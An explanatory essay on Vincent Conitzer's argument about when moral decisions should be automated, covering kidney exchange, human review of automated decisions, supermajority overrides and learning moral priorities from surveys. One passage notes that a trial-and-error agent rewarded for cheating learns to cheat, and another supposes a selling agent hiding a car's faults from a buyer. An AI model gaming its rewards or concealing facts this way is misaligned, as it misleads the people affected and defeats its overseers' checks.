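# Vincent Conitzer on when moral decisions should be automated

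## The question the essay asks

In automated moral decision making, an AI system makes a choice that trades off people's welfare, rights or claims, and no person decides the individual case. Vincent Conitzer's *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2024) is a short essay on why this may happen. Conitzer gives seven reasons, including speed and cost, and describes a risk that comes with each.

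Conitzer is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and of computer science and philosophy at Oxford, where he leads technical AI engagement at the Institute for Ethics in AI. His Carnegie Mellon profile page lists the Social Choice and Welfare Prize among his awards. Throughout his work on ethics, he draws on social choice theory, the study of rules, such as voting rules, that combine many people's judgments into one. He wrote the 2024 book *Moral AI: And How We Get There* with Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong.

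The essay began as an invited talk, "Automated Moral Decision Making by Learning from Humans: Why and How", given in Macao on 21 August 2023 at a workshop on ethics and trust held alongside IJCAI, a large AI conference. It appeared that November in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Ethics and Trust in Human-AI Collaboration* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 2023), and Conitzer posted the same text to the preprint server arXiv on 10 July 2024. Because the text dates from 2023, some of its remarks about what AI cannot yet do need checking against later developments. The essay is almost entirely about why to automate moral decisions, with only a few sentences and some references on how to do it.

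### Moral decisions and kidney exchange

A moral decision is any choice that trades off people's welfare, rights or claims, whether or not whoever makes it calls it moral. For example, a receptionist at a doctor's surgery may have one appointment left for the day and two callers, one with a feverish child and one who has waited two weeks to be seen for a bad back. The receptionist would probably call this scheduling, but it is a moral decision because giving the appointment to one caller denies it to the other. If booking software assigns the appointment and nobody looks at the case, the surgery has automated the decision.

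Conitzer has long thought of moral dilemmas broadly. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues took "a very broad view" of what makes a moral dilemma, and the first example they worked through was a game about sharing money.

The most important example in this line of work is kidney exchange. Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative willing to give one, but the patient's body would reject it. A kidney exchange lets these patients swap donors. In the simplest case, two patients each receive a kidney from the other's donor. Larger swaps are also possible, and algorithms from AI research already determine which patients receive which kidneys.

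Suppose now that pair A could swap with pair B or pair C, but B and C cannot swap with each other. Either match yields two transplants, so counting transplants can't settle whether the patient in B or the patient in C should go without. The tie has to be broken some other way, such as by age, health, whether a patient has children to look after, or a coin toss. Choosing any of these is a moral choice, even if a programmer made it years ago without thinking of it as one.

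### The missing framework

Conitzer begins by observing that people already let AI choose their driving route, the articles they read and even the people they might date, but are often less comfortable when a decision has a significant moral component. Conitzer argues that one good reason for this discomfort is that nobody has a clean, mathematically precise framework for moral reasoning.

Other kinds of reasoning do have formal frameworks, and AI has done well with them. In logic, a SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a long logical formula true, or shows that there is none. In 2023 Bernardo Subercaseaux and Marijn Heule used this kind of tool to settle a puzzle about numbering the squares of an infinite grid, where two squares that both carry the number k must be more than k steps apart. They showed that the grid can be filled using the numbers 1 through 15, but not with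 fewer. Probability theory provides a framework for reasoning under uncertainty, and it underlies software that helps monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Game theory provides one for strategic reasoning, and it led to poker programs that beat the best humans.

The obvious candidate for ethics is some form of act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most total welfare. It is easy to write down, and a computer could in principle maximise welfare. Conitzer objects with a familiar case from moral philosophy. A patient comes to hospital with a minor illness, and several others there will die without transplants. Killing the first patient and giving the organs to the others would leave more people alive. Under a simplistic version of the theory, that is the right act, a conclusion most people find monstrous.

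A utilitarian can answer that people would soon stop going to a hospital that killed its patients, or that the theory should be applied to general rules instead of single acts. Conitzer criticizes only simplistic versions of utilitarianism, so these replies do not refute him. They lead to his second claim, that existing ethical frameworks are highly controversial and lack broad endorsement. He thinks a better one is unlikely to emerge soon.

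The simple theory is hard to patch because a sum of welfare leaves out the considerations people appeal to when they reject the organ harvest. Conitzer and colleagues had listed these: the difference between doing harm and allowing it, the intention behind the act, rules such as "Don't kill", the rights of the patient and the role of the doctor. The 2017 paper also describes an attempt to build one such consideration into game theory, which is instructive because it partly works.

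In the trust game, player 1 has $100 and may hand back any part of it to the experimenter, who triples that part and passes it to player 2. Player 2 may then return as much as he likes. If player 1 hands back $50, player 2 receives $150, and if he returns $75, she finishes with $125. Standard game theory assumes that both players care only about their own money. Player 2 would then return nothing, and player 1, foreseeing this, would hand over nothing. Real people generally give money in both roles, probably in part because many feel it would be wrong to exploit someone who has just trusted them.

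Conitzer and colleagues think that what player 2 owes depends on what player 1 has just done for him, so they don't think it's enough to assume that he is kind and add some weight for her winnings to his own. An earlier method by Joshua Letchford, Conitzer and Kamal Jain, from 2008, accounts for this by solving the game as if both players were selfish, using the solution to change their preferences, and solving the game again. In the selfish solution, player 1 keeps her $100 and player 2 gets nothing. In the second round, player 2 wants her to end up with at least $100, provided he does no worse than he did in the selfish solution. If she hands over $50, he now wants to return at least $50 of his $150, and he can do so and still come out well ahead.

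So a moral idea, roughly "do not betray people who trust you", can be expressed mathematically. But the method covers only games with two players who can both see everything that has happened, and the notation cannot express some other moral ideas. In one example, a runaway train will kill one person unless player 1 diverts it, in which case it will kill a different person. A game tree shows the two options as mirror images, yet many people think that diverting the train is wrong and leaving it alone is not. Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one option at each decision point as the "passive" one. They expect to need further additions, for instance to record what each person deserves. In a footnote to the later essay, Conitzer writes that frameworks built around one ethical issue are more likely to succeed, but that this narrow focus will also limit their use.

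Conitzer's own list of things people happily leave to AI exposes a weakness in his argument. There is no accepted mathematical theory of a good date or of an article worth reading, so the lack of a framework cannot be the only reason people are uneasy about moral decisions. The stakes must also matter, as must the fact that the person harmed by a bad decision is often not the one who chose to use the system. Conitzer calls the missing framework "one good reason" for concern, which allows for others.

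### Learning ethics without a theory

If no theory is available to program in, an AI system might still learn. Conitzer considers two ways it could do so.

An AI system might learn ethics from scratch by acting in an environment rich enough for moral behaviour to emerge. Conitzer grants that this is conceivable in principle. The closest existing example he names is Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds in which several learning agents must interact, but he expects even that to fall short. Even in a rich enough world, it is still unclear how to train a system so that it learns ethics. Conitzer does not explain why, but part of the difficulty is that an agent that learns by trial and error learns whatever earns reward. If cheating is rewarded, the agent will learn to cheat, and if a designer adjusts the rewards until it stops, the ethics comes from the designer rather than being learned from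 scratch.

The other way is to learn from people, which Conitzer calls perhaps the most promising approach for now. Researchers can collect human judgments about one kind of case, such as who should get a kidney, and combine them. Or they can rely on a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data, to pick up moral judgment along with everything else it learns.

People make moral mistakes, and a system that learns from them may learn the mistakes too. In 2017 Conitzer and colleagues offered two replies. If the errors differ from person to person, combining many people's views should cancel them out, and the combined judgment may be better than any single person's. A learning system might also find general principles in the data that nobody had noticed. The first reply depends on errors being independent. Averaging won't remove a prejudice that most of the people consulted share,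 and the result will look more authoritative than it should. In the later essay Conitzer says only that human moral decision making "is surely not perfect" and that concern about the approach is natural.

Conitzer then turns to the question in his title. He asks why we shouldn't leave moral decisions to people, given that there is no agreed theory of ethics, no way for machines to learn ethics from scratch, and only flawed teachers for them to learn from.

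### How the contrast with logic looks in 2026

The first step of the argument has been severely tested since 2023, when Conitzer wrote that AI techniques could help prove "certain kinds of theorems". By August 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers was discussing ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that OpenAI had just solved (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, 2026). One was a problem he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists two more recent results from language models. One is formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

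All this fits Conitzer's contrast, since the most striking progress came in a field with a precise framework. But the framework now has a different role. A SAT solver works entirely within formal logic, whereas a language model can come up with ideas in any way, and formal logic is used to check the finished proof. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, makes the same connection for training: reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers, and it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Perhaps, then, AI could do without a complete theory of ethics if it had a dependable way of telling good moral decisions from bad ones. That is a weaker requirement, but ethics does not obviously meet it either,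 since people agree about the organ harvest but not about whether a younger patient should come before an older one.

AI's record is weaker outside the checkable fields. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found something similar in November, according to Newsroom America. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

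Only the last of these comes near ethics, and scoring arguments is still a different skill from treating people well. Many decent people would be poor at it. Scoring arguments less well than humans also doesn't show how a model would compare with an exhausted doctor. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that skill at proving theorems doesn't guarantee good judgment where nobody can check the answer. Kelly and colleagues found that it doesn't even guarantee reliability on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models they tested got 96 to 98 percent right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

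Ethics may also be more deeply open-ended than research. Experts can agree that a paper is bad, and a promising line of research eventually succeeds or fails. After a kidney exchange, doctors will learn whether the transplant worked, but not whether the right patient received the kidney. This part of Conitzer's argument is therefore about as strong as it was in 2023, regardless of what has happened in mathematics since.

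### What Conitzer does and does not claim

Conitzer answers his question with the list of seven reasons. He notes that the reasons overlap, that one use of AI can draw on several of them, and that the list is presumably incomplete. He doesn't try to show that the benefits outweigh the downsides in any of his examples. He hopes the list will be useful even to someone who opposes every application on it, if only to understand why others go ahead. In the conclusion, he adds that automation isn't necessarily a good idea just because one of the reasons applies.

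Conitzer also says that he will not discuss the risks that arise when people make moral decisions. This limits what a reader can take from the essay, because the choice between a person and a machine depends on how each fails, and he systematically examines only the machine's failures.

Conitzer's wording also shifts. In the title, he asks why we *should* ever automate moral decisions, which calls for a justification. In the abstract, he promises reasons why we should *expect* AI systems to take part in such decisions, which is a forecast. When he introduces the list, he uses a wording that falls between the two, speaking of reasons why we "may yet want" AI systems to do moral reasoning. These claims need separate support. For example, saving money is an excellent reason to expect an agency short of funds to automate. But it justifies automating only if the savings are worth what the people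 subject to the decisions lose, and Conitzer declines to make that comparison.

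## Seven reasons to automate, and the risk in each

Conitzer attaches a risk to each reason because he thinks that knowing why someone automated a decision often helps show what could go wrong and how to limit it. Most of his discussion of risk concerns human review, in which a person checks the system's decision and can overrule it. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, had already given brief versions of the first three reasons: speed, scale and complex optimization.

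### Speed and scale

Suppose an accident happens directly in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake hard, at some risk to its occupants, or swerve and risk hitting a car in the next lane. This is a moral decision, since each option shifts danger from some people to others. Handing control to an occupant would help little, because someone who hasn't been watching the road can't take in the situation in time. Cybersecurity and cyberwarfare also require decisions this fast.

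Conitzer claims only that having a human take over at the critical moment is unlikely to solve the problem. He leaves aside whether people should instead avoid such situations, by doing without self-driving cars or by securing their systems better.

Conitzer warns that when a decision is automated for speed, there seems to be no inherent limit on how bad the consequences can be, because nobody has a chance to review it. What the system controls may still limit the harm. A single car can hurt only the people near it, whereas an automated response to a cyberattack might take down a hospital's network. Designers can therefore reduce the danger by restricting what a fast system controls. People can also debate in advance how much risk a car's occupants should bear to protect others, and study crashes afterwards.

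Scale is a reason to automate when there are too many decisions for people to handle. An advertising platform must decide whether to show each user a potentially sensitive ad, and the right choice depends on details about that user. A gambling ad, for instance, may be harmless to most people but hurt someone trying to quit gambling. These decisions matter a great deal together, even though each one matters little. A person who spent ten seconds checking each decision would need about 2,800 hours to check a million of them, which is well over a year of full-time work.

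Conitzer suggests reviewing a sample of decisions periodically, and more often when the individual decisions are more important. He thinks this naturally limits how badly things can go if it is done well. It does for common errors, but a rare error can slip through, and software may repeat it every time the same circumstances come up. Suppose a platform makes 10 million decisions a day and always mishandles one kind of case that comes up once in 100,000 decisions, so it makes 100 bad decisions a day. A reviewer who checks 1,000 random decisions daily has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one of them on any given day. The chance rises to only about 26 percent over 30 days, and by then the platform has made 3,000 bad decisions.

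Some errors don't show up in any single case. If a platform shows ads for well-paid jobs to men slightly more often than to equally qualified women, each decision may look reasonable. A reviewer needs statistics on all the decisions to find the bias.

One advantage of shared errors is that a single repair can correct every copy of the software. But an attempted repair can fail, as it did at the robotaxi company Waymo. The company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. It had no public freeway service when Conitzer gave his talk in 2023, and opened one only in November 2025. After its cars drove into work zones in May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides and filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles, as Popa (2026) recounts in *California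 bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Even so, on 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the state soon barred the company from all California freeways.

Waymo said the incidents on that freeway caused no collisions or injuries. They were probably failures to recognise or respond to a closure rather than hard choices between one person's safety and another's. The case is therefore evidence about how errors spread through a fleet, but little evidence about how well the cars handle dilemmas.

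### Complex optimization and the menu argument

In a kidney exchange, the moral decision involves a search that people cannot do by hand. In the standard model, as Freedman and colleagues describe it, each patient and donor form a pair, and an arrow runs from one pair to another when the first pair's donor can give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A swap is a closed loop of arrows. Exchanges typically limit loops to two, three or four pairs, because all the transplants in a loop must happen at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had received a kidney.

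The program looks for a set of loops in which no pair appears twice. Once an exchange allows loops of three, finding the set with the most transplants is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Conitzer adds that the number of transplants may not be the right goal, and that perhaps factors such as age, or even a criminal record, should count as well.

Conitzer objects to having the program propose several possible matchings and a committee of people choose among them on ethical grounds. The committee can choose only from the matchings it is shown, and if the program does no moral reasoning of its own, nothing guarantees that these include the best matching, or even a good one. Listing every reasonable matching would solve this, but there are generally exponentially many, and searching through them is the job people wanted the program to do.

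Even simple ties, like the one in which pair A could swap with either pair B or pair C, quickly multiply the options. Suppose an exchange contains 20 such groups of three pairs, and that for medical reasons no pair can swap outside its group. Every largest matching yields 40 transplants. Since each group offers two choices, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 such matchings. A committee that spent one minute on each would need about two years, working day and night.

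So the committee gets a short list of perhaps ten matchings. A program with no moral criterion might list the first ten it finds. If it works through the combinations in order, changing the last groups first, those ten differ only in the last four groups, because four two-way ties already give 16 combinations. In each of the other 16 groups, the same patient misses out in every matching on the list. The program's arbitrary listing order has already settled 16 of the 20 ties, even though the committee believes it is choosing who gets a kidney. Choosing the ten at random would avoid this problem, but the list would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the committee's favourite.

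Listing only the largest matchings is a moral choice too. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, an exchange can carry out either a three-way swap or a two-way swap, and one patient can get a kidney only through the two-way swap. Their method always chooses the three-way swap, whoever the patients are. Someone could argue that the excluded patient has a stronger claim than the two who would lose out under the two-way swap, but a committee that saw only the largest matchings would never consider that argument.

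The example with 20 ties is too easy because the ties are independent. A committee could settle them one at a time, making 20 decisions instead of choosing among a million matchings. In a real exchange, the possible swaps often overlap, so giving one patient a kidney changes who else can receive one. Even then, the committee could state its priorities in advance and have the program find the matching that best satisfies them. Conitzer and his colleagues propose something similar, in which the program learns the priorities from people's survey answers. The argument therefore allows people to set the priorities, but the program still has to apply them, and no person decides the individual case.

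A lottery doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone still has to decide what makes a set of probabilities fair. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) considers lotteries over all the largest matchings, which give each pair some probability of a transplant. In one of the two-way ties, let one patient's chance be p and the other's 1 − p. The sum is always 1, so maximising it doesn't settle whether to toss a coin or always favour the same patient. Maximising the product, p(1 − p), requires a coin toss.

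Conitzer thinks review can limit the risk here, for example by comparing the program's decision with a human one in every instance to make sure the program's is better. Comparing two matchings is easier than searching through a million, and it could catch a terrible one. But the reviewers need a standard for "better". If the goal is to maximize transplants, a matching that gives 40 is better than one that gives 38. If both give 40 but to different patients, the reviewers need to know whose claims are stronger, which is the question the program was meant to resolve. The program could use their standard as its objective if they can write it down. Otherwise, the comparison shows only which matching they prefer.

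### Better world models

An AI system may sometimes predict the consequences of a decision better than people can. Conitzer's first example is a system that designs drugs. To choose which drug to propose, the system has to weigh each drug's likely effectiveness against its likely side effects. Researchers would presumably run a randomised trial before anyone prescribed the drug, but starting a trial is itself a decision with significant consequences. They could ask the system for its reasons and make that decision themselves, but its model of how the drugs work may not translate well into ordinary language. The menu problem also applies here, because the system still selects which drugs people consider.

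In his second example, a system recommends a treatment for a particular patient. Doctors can't run a trial first, and overworked ones may be too rushed or tired to study the recommendation properly. The system may have to weigh the patient's pain against the chance of survival, or the patient's needs against those of others who could use the same scarce resources. It might even favour an unusual treatment partly because doctors would learn something that helps future patients.

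Conitzer thinks the risks are significantly higher when people can't follow a system's reasons well enough to review its decisions. But people can sometimes check a system's results without understanding its reasons. A trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why, so the drug example is less worrying than the patient example.

This reason also supports automating predictions more directly than automating moral decisions. Suppose a system predicts that one treatment gives a 70 percent chance of survival with severe pain, and another gives 60 percent with little pain. The patient can accept both predictions and still make the choice. Conitzer needs another reason to justify leaving the choice to the system, such as too many options for anyone to consider, or no time to ask the patient.

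### Transparency of process

A clear policy can be better than case-by-case judgment, because human decision makers may be biased or corrupt and seldom show their reasoning. Conitzer argues that committing to a particular AI system brings at least some of the benefits of a clear policy. Auditors can test the system on many inputs, and nobody can bribe it. In a kidney exchange, for example, an auditor could submit the same patient twice, changing only the home address, to see whether the result changed, while a human committee would notice the repetition. Conitzer also mentions the allocation of housing and, with much more caution, criminal justice.

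Conitzer acknowledges that AI systems can have unfair biases of their own, for instance from their training data, and that people may conclude that some applications always need a human in the loop. Although nobody can bribe software, someone could bribe the people who build it, update it or enter the data. A short written rule, such as a published points system for housing, is also easier to inspect than a learned model. Transparency is therefore a reason to have a fixed policy, but it favours AI only where a simple rule would work badly or where, as in kidney exchange, people couldn't carry out the policy by hand.

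Human review can bring back bias and bribery if officials can overrule the system whenever they like. But if they promise never to overrule it, its mistakes go uncorrected. As a possible compromise, Conitzer suggests letting people overrule the system only if a supermajority of human judges agrees.

He doesn't work the proposal out, but an example with illustrative numbers shows the trade-off. In it, nine judges vote independently. Each has a 20 percent chance of voting to overrule the system when it is right, and a 60 percent chance of voting to correct it when it is wrong. The table compares three rules.

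| Votes needed to overrule | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, acting alone | 20% | 60% |
| Five of nine | 2% | 73% |
| Six of nine | 0.3% | 48% |

Requiring six votes almost eliminates mistaken interventions and makes bribery much harder. But it leaves more than half of the system's errors in place, and a simple majority would correct far more of them. A supermajority therefore makes most sense where people fear tampering more than they fear the system's own mistakes. Judges who share a prejudice would do worse than these figures, because their votes wouldn't be independent. A panel of nine also can't hear every case, and whoever chooses its cases could be biased or corrupt too.

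### Poor human judgment and economic efficiency

Conitzer's sixth reason is that people sometimes make poor moral decisions. Drinking, tiredness, illness and a personal stake in the outcome can all distort judgment. He imagines an AI application that checks the emails someone tries to send after a late night of drinking. In one email, the user tells a friend to ditch the man the friend was just talking to because he is untrustworthy. The user would probably regret the message in the morning, but may also be right about the man. Holding the message back would protect the user but might leave the friend in danger.

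As with speed, there may be no time for review. In the email case, though, another person could limit the risk by quickly checking the message if it seemed important enough. But that person would have to read private mail, and a warning that arrives the next morning may be useless. The sender's drunkenness is also only a reason for someone else to decide, and that could be a sober friend instead of a machine. The case for a machine requires that nobody suitable is awake or that the sender prefers no person read the message.

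The last reason is economic efficiency. Conitzer describes a government health hotline where callers would do better if they immediately reached a well-trained person. The government uses AI anyway because it is cheaper, and the system decides which callers get one of the few human staff. The government could spend the savings on teaching people how to prevent illness, for example. As with scale, he recommends regularly reviewing a sample of decisions and checking the more important ones more often.

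Cost is a different kind of reason from speed. The government could hire more hotline staff, but no amount of money would let a person make a considered decision in the instant before a crash. The government made a moral decision when it set the hotline's budget, and reviewing individual calls wouldn't change that decision. Scale is also often partly a matter of cost, since people could check a million ads if someone paid for the 2,800 hours.

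### How the reason for automating affects review

The table below sets the seven reasons side by side. The last column mostly follows Conitzer, who writes less about what review costs.

| Reason | Can a person review the decision? | What review costs | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Not in time | The chance to act | No inherent limit |
| Scale | Yes, in a sample | Staff time | Limited if review is good, though rare shared errors may survive |
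| Complex optimization | Yes, by comparison with a human decision | Time, and agreement on what counts as better | Limited |
| Better world models | Not effectively, if people can't follow the reasons | Expert time, perhaps for little benefit | Significantly higher |
| Transparency of process | Yes | Some of the protection against bias and bribery | Higher if nobody may overrule the system |
| Poor human judgment | Sometimes, by another person | Delay and privacy | Limited if someone else can check, otherwise high |
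| Economic efficiency | Yes, in a sample | Part of the savings | Limited if review is good |

One application can fall under several reasons, and their safeguards can conflict. Conitzer uses kidney exchange to illustrate both complex optimization and transparency. He suggests that people check each of the program's decisions when the reason is optimization, but warns that letting people overrule decisions may take away much of the benefit when the reason is transparency. An exchange could reduce the conflict by comparing human and machine decisions on past cases before adopting the program, and then allowing very few exceptions.

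### AI agents acting for users

AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, have brought speed and scale into everyday life since 2023. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can fill out forms, negotiate for its user and keep working after the user closes the app. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI made its agents, called dots, available to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. One use described in its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is rearranging volunteers' shifts when an event has a scheduling conflict.

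Many of these decisions are moral ones, though few users would call them that. Whoever rearranges the shifts decides who loses an evening. Meta mentions selling a car for more money, and an agent negotiating the sale may have to decide how much to tell the buyer about the car's faults.

Meta's AI agent Muse asks its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything that reaches the internet. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives recognised that people who must approve every small action may start approving without thinking. Muse therefore goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. This resembles Conitzer's advice to review important decisions more often.

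However, the person who approves an agent's message to a car buyer is the seller, and Conitzer lists a personal stake among the things that bias human judgment. The buyer, who would pay for any fault the agent didn't mention, does not review the message.

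## How a machine could learn moral priorities from people

Under the menu argument, people still have the important job of setting the priorities that the program applies. Conitzer helped build an example of how to do this years before the essay. Between autumn 2016 and summer 2017, Freedman and colleagues surveyed people online about who should get a kidney, turned the answers into scores and built the scores into a kidney exchange algorithm. This method, in which researchers infer people's priorities from their choices between cases, is called preference elicitation.

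### The kidney exchange study

The team first asked 100 members of the public to each name four facts about a patient that a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that shouldn't. The counts were 53 to 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, and 44 to 9 for general health. Having dependents was next at only 18 to 5, so the team kept the top three. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total. People answering an open question also name only what comes to mind. Few brought up criminal records, but more might have approved of using them if asked directly.

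For a second survey, the team gave each of the three attributes two possible values, which makes 8 patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged every pair, choosing which of the two patients should get a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices.

The team then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile a positive score p. In this model, people choose profile i over profile j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). A computer finds the scores that best fit people's choices. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team set the highest to 1.

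| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
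| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

According to the model, a randomly chosen respondent would pick the top profile over the next one about 81 percent of the time, since 1/1.236 ≈ 0.81. The scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly, so they don't show that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

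Freedman and colleagues also never asked survey respondents whether two patients of one kind should outrank three of another, so they used the scores only to break ties. Among the largest matchings, their program picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

They tested the program on 20 simulated exchanges, each covering five years. It matched about 62 percent of pairs with or without the priorities. Every profile did about equally well without the priorities, but with them the program matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Nearly all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

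The results barely changed when the team replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. When a tie comes down to one patient or another, only their order can matter, so small errors in the scores are fairly harmless. But a modest majority also decides every such tie. The model implies that about 60 percent of people would favor the young heavy drinker, ranked third, over the older light drinker, ranked fourth, yet the program would choose the young heavy drinker in every one-for-one tie between them.

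Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. Their respondents may not have been representative, two patient ages were too few, and people judging a patient with skin cancer in remission should hear the prognosis from an expert. The researchers wanted patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff to help set any priorities used in practice. The study shows that the technical steps can be combined, but it does not settle whose priorities an exchange should use.

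### Combining judgments that conflict

The kidney study pooled everyone's choices into one set of scores. Researchers could instead work out each person's priorities separately and then combine them, but this is harder than it looks. In his lecture slides *Social Choice for Moral AI*, Conitzer illustrates the difficulty with three environmental harms: throwing away a bag of trash, burning a gallon of gasoline and clearing a square metre of forest. Three voters each say how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another.

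| | Gallons of gasoline as bad as one bag of trash | Square metres of forest as bad as one gallon | Square metres of forest as bad as one bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 3 | 200 | 600 |
| Median | 2 | 200 | 300 |

Each voter's answers are consistent. For voter 1, a bag is as bad as 2 gallons and a gallon is as bad as 100 square metres, so a bag is as bad as 200 square metres. The medians are inconsistent, because converting a bag to gallons and then to square metres gives 2 × 200 = 400, but the median in the last column is 300. A government that adopted all three medians would get different answers depending on whether it converted through gallons or compared bags with square metres directly.

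An obvious fix is to consider only consistent answers and pick the one with the smallest total difference from the voters' numbers. This gives 1.5 gallons to the bag, 200 square metres to the gallon and 300 to the bag. But the forest figures run into the hundreds, so differences in them outweigh differences in the gasoline figures. If the voters measure forest in hectares instead, their forest figures shrink by a factor of 10,000, and the best answer becomes 2 gallons to the bag, 150 square metres to the gallon and 300 to the bag. The change of unit has made a bag of trash a third worse in terms of gasoline, although no voter has changed their mind.

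Conitzer's solution is to measure the distance between the numbers' logarithms. The difference between log 100 and log 200 is the same as the difference between log 0.01 and log 0.02, because each depends only on the ratio between the two numbers. Changing the unit multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The distance is also the same whether voters give gallons per bag or bags per gallon. Conitzer reports a theorem that, within the family of distance rules he considers and given a minor technical condition, only the logarithmic rule is independent of units in this way.

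For the three voters, the slides give the answer (2, 200, 400), but (1.5, 200, 300) and (2, 150, 300) tie with it for best, each with a total distance of log 36. Those two are the answers that the earlier rule gave in square metres and in hectares. Taking logarithms stops the choice of unit from determining the answer, but people still need some other way to break the tie.

The same trouble could arise in kidney allocation if people said how many years on the waiting list, and how many expected years of life, should count as much as one child. Conitzer also asks who should get a vote and how to bring in expert knowledge. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), he, Rachel Freedman and others considered such questions for general-purpose AI models, which companies train partly on people's ratings of their answers. They argued that social choice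 theory can help developers decide what to do when the raters disagree.

### Correcting human errors

Conitzer and colleagues hoped that combining many people's views would cancel out their mistakes, but this works only if the mistakes are largely independent. Suppose 101 people vote on a case that has a right answer, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers everyone's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time.

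Conitzer and colleagues add that a learning program may produce judgments that conflict with some of those it learned from. This is useful when the original judgments were slips but less welcome when they were a minority's considered view, and the program can't distinguish the two cases from the choices alone.

*Moral AI* proposes a method that tries to deal with shared errors before any voting. The book calls the method a hybrid because it neither programs in a complete moral theory nor leaves a machine to find its own patterns in human judgments. Conitzer's slides on the book list eight steps. Researchers ask lay people which features of a case matter morally, refine and add to the list, and confirm it. They then construct cases in which the features conflict and ask people which act is wrong. They correct the answers for bias, ignorance and inconsistency before building a model of each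 individual and combining the individuals into groups.

Ignorance is the easiest of the three to correct, since researchers can give people the facts. They can also show people when two of their answers conflict and let them choose one. Bias is harder to correct, because someone has to decide which preferences are prejudices. A respondent who favours the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old may be thinking about the years of life each could gain, or may value old people less. Freedman and colleagues kept race out of their patient descriptions, which stops a program from using it directly, but they acknowledged that subtler biases could remain.

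### People change their answers

Researchers who ask each survey question only once, as in the kidney study, assume that people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, including Conitzer, tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). In the larger of two studies, people chose between two kidney patients at a time in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which recurred with the patients and their details in a different order. The team analysed responses from the 52 people who answered at least 300 questions.

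The researchers measured response stability, which is how often a person gave their own most frequent answer to a repeated question. It can't fall below 50 percent. Average stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 percent on three easy cases and between 85.8 and 87.9 percent on three contested ones. In one contested case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Participants chose patient A 53 percent of the time.

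Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer when they went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 in the case just described. Their answers were also less stable when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients about equally. This complicates preference elicitation, because close decisions reveal the most about how someone weighs one consideration against another.

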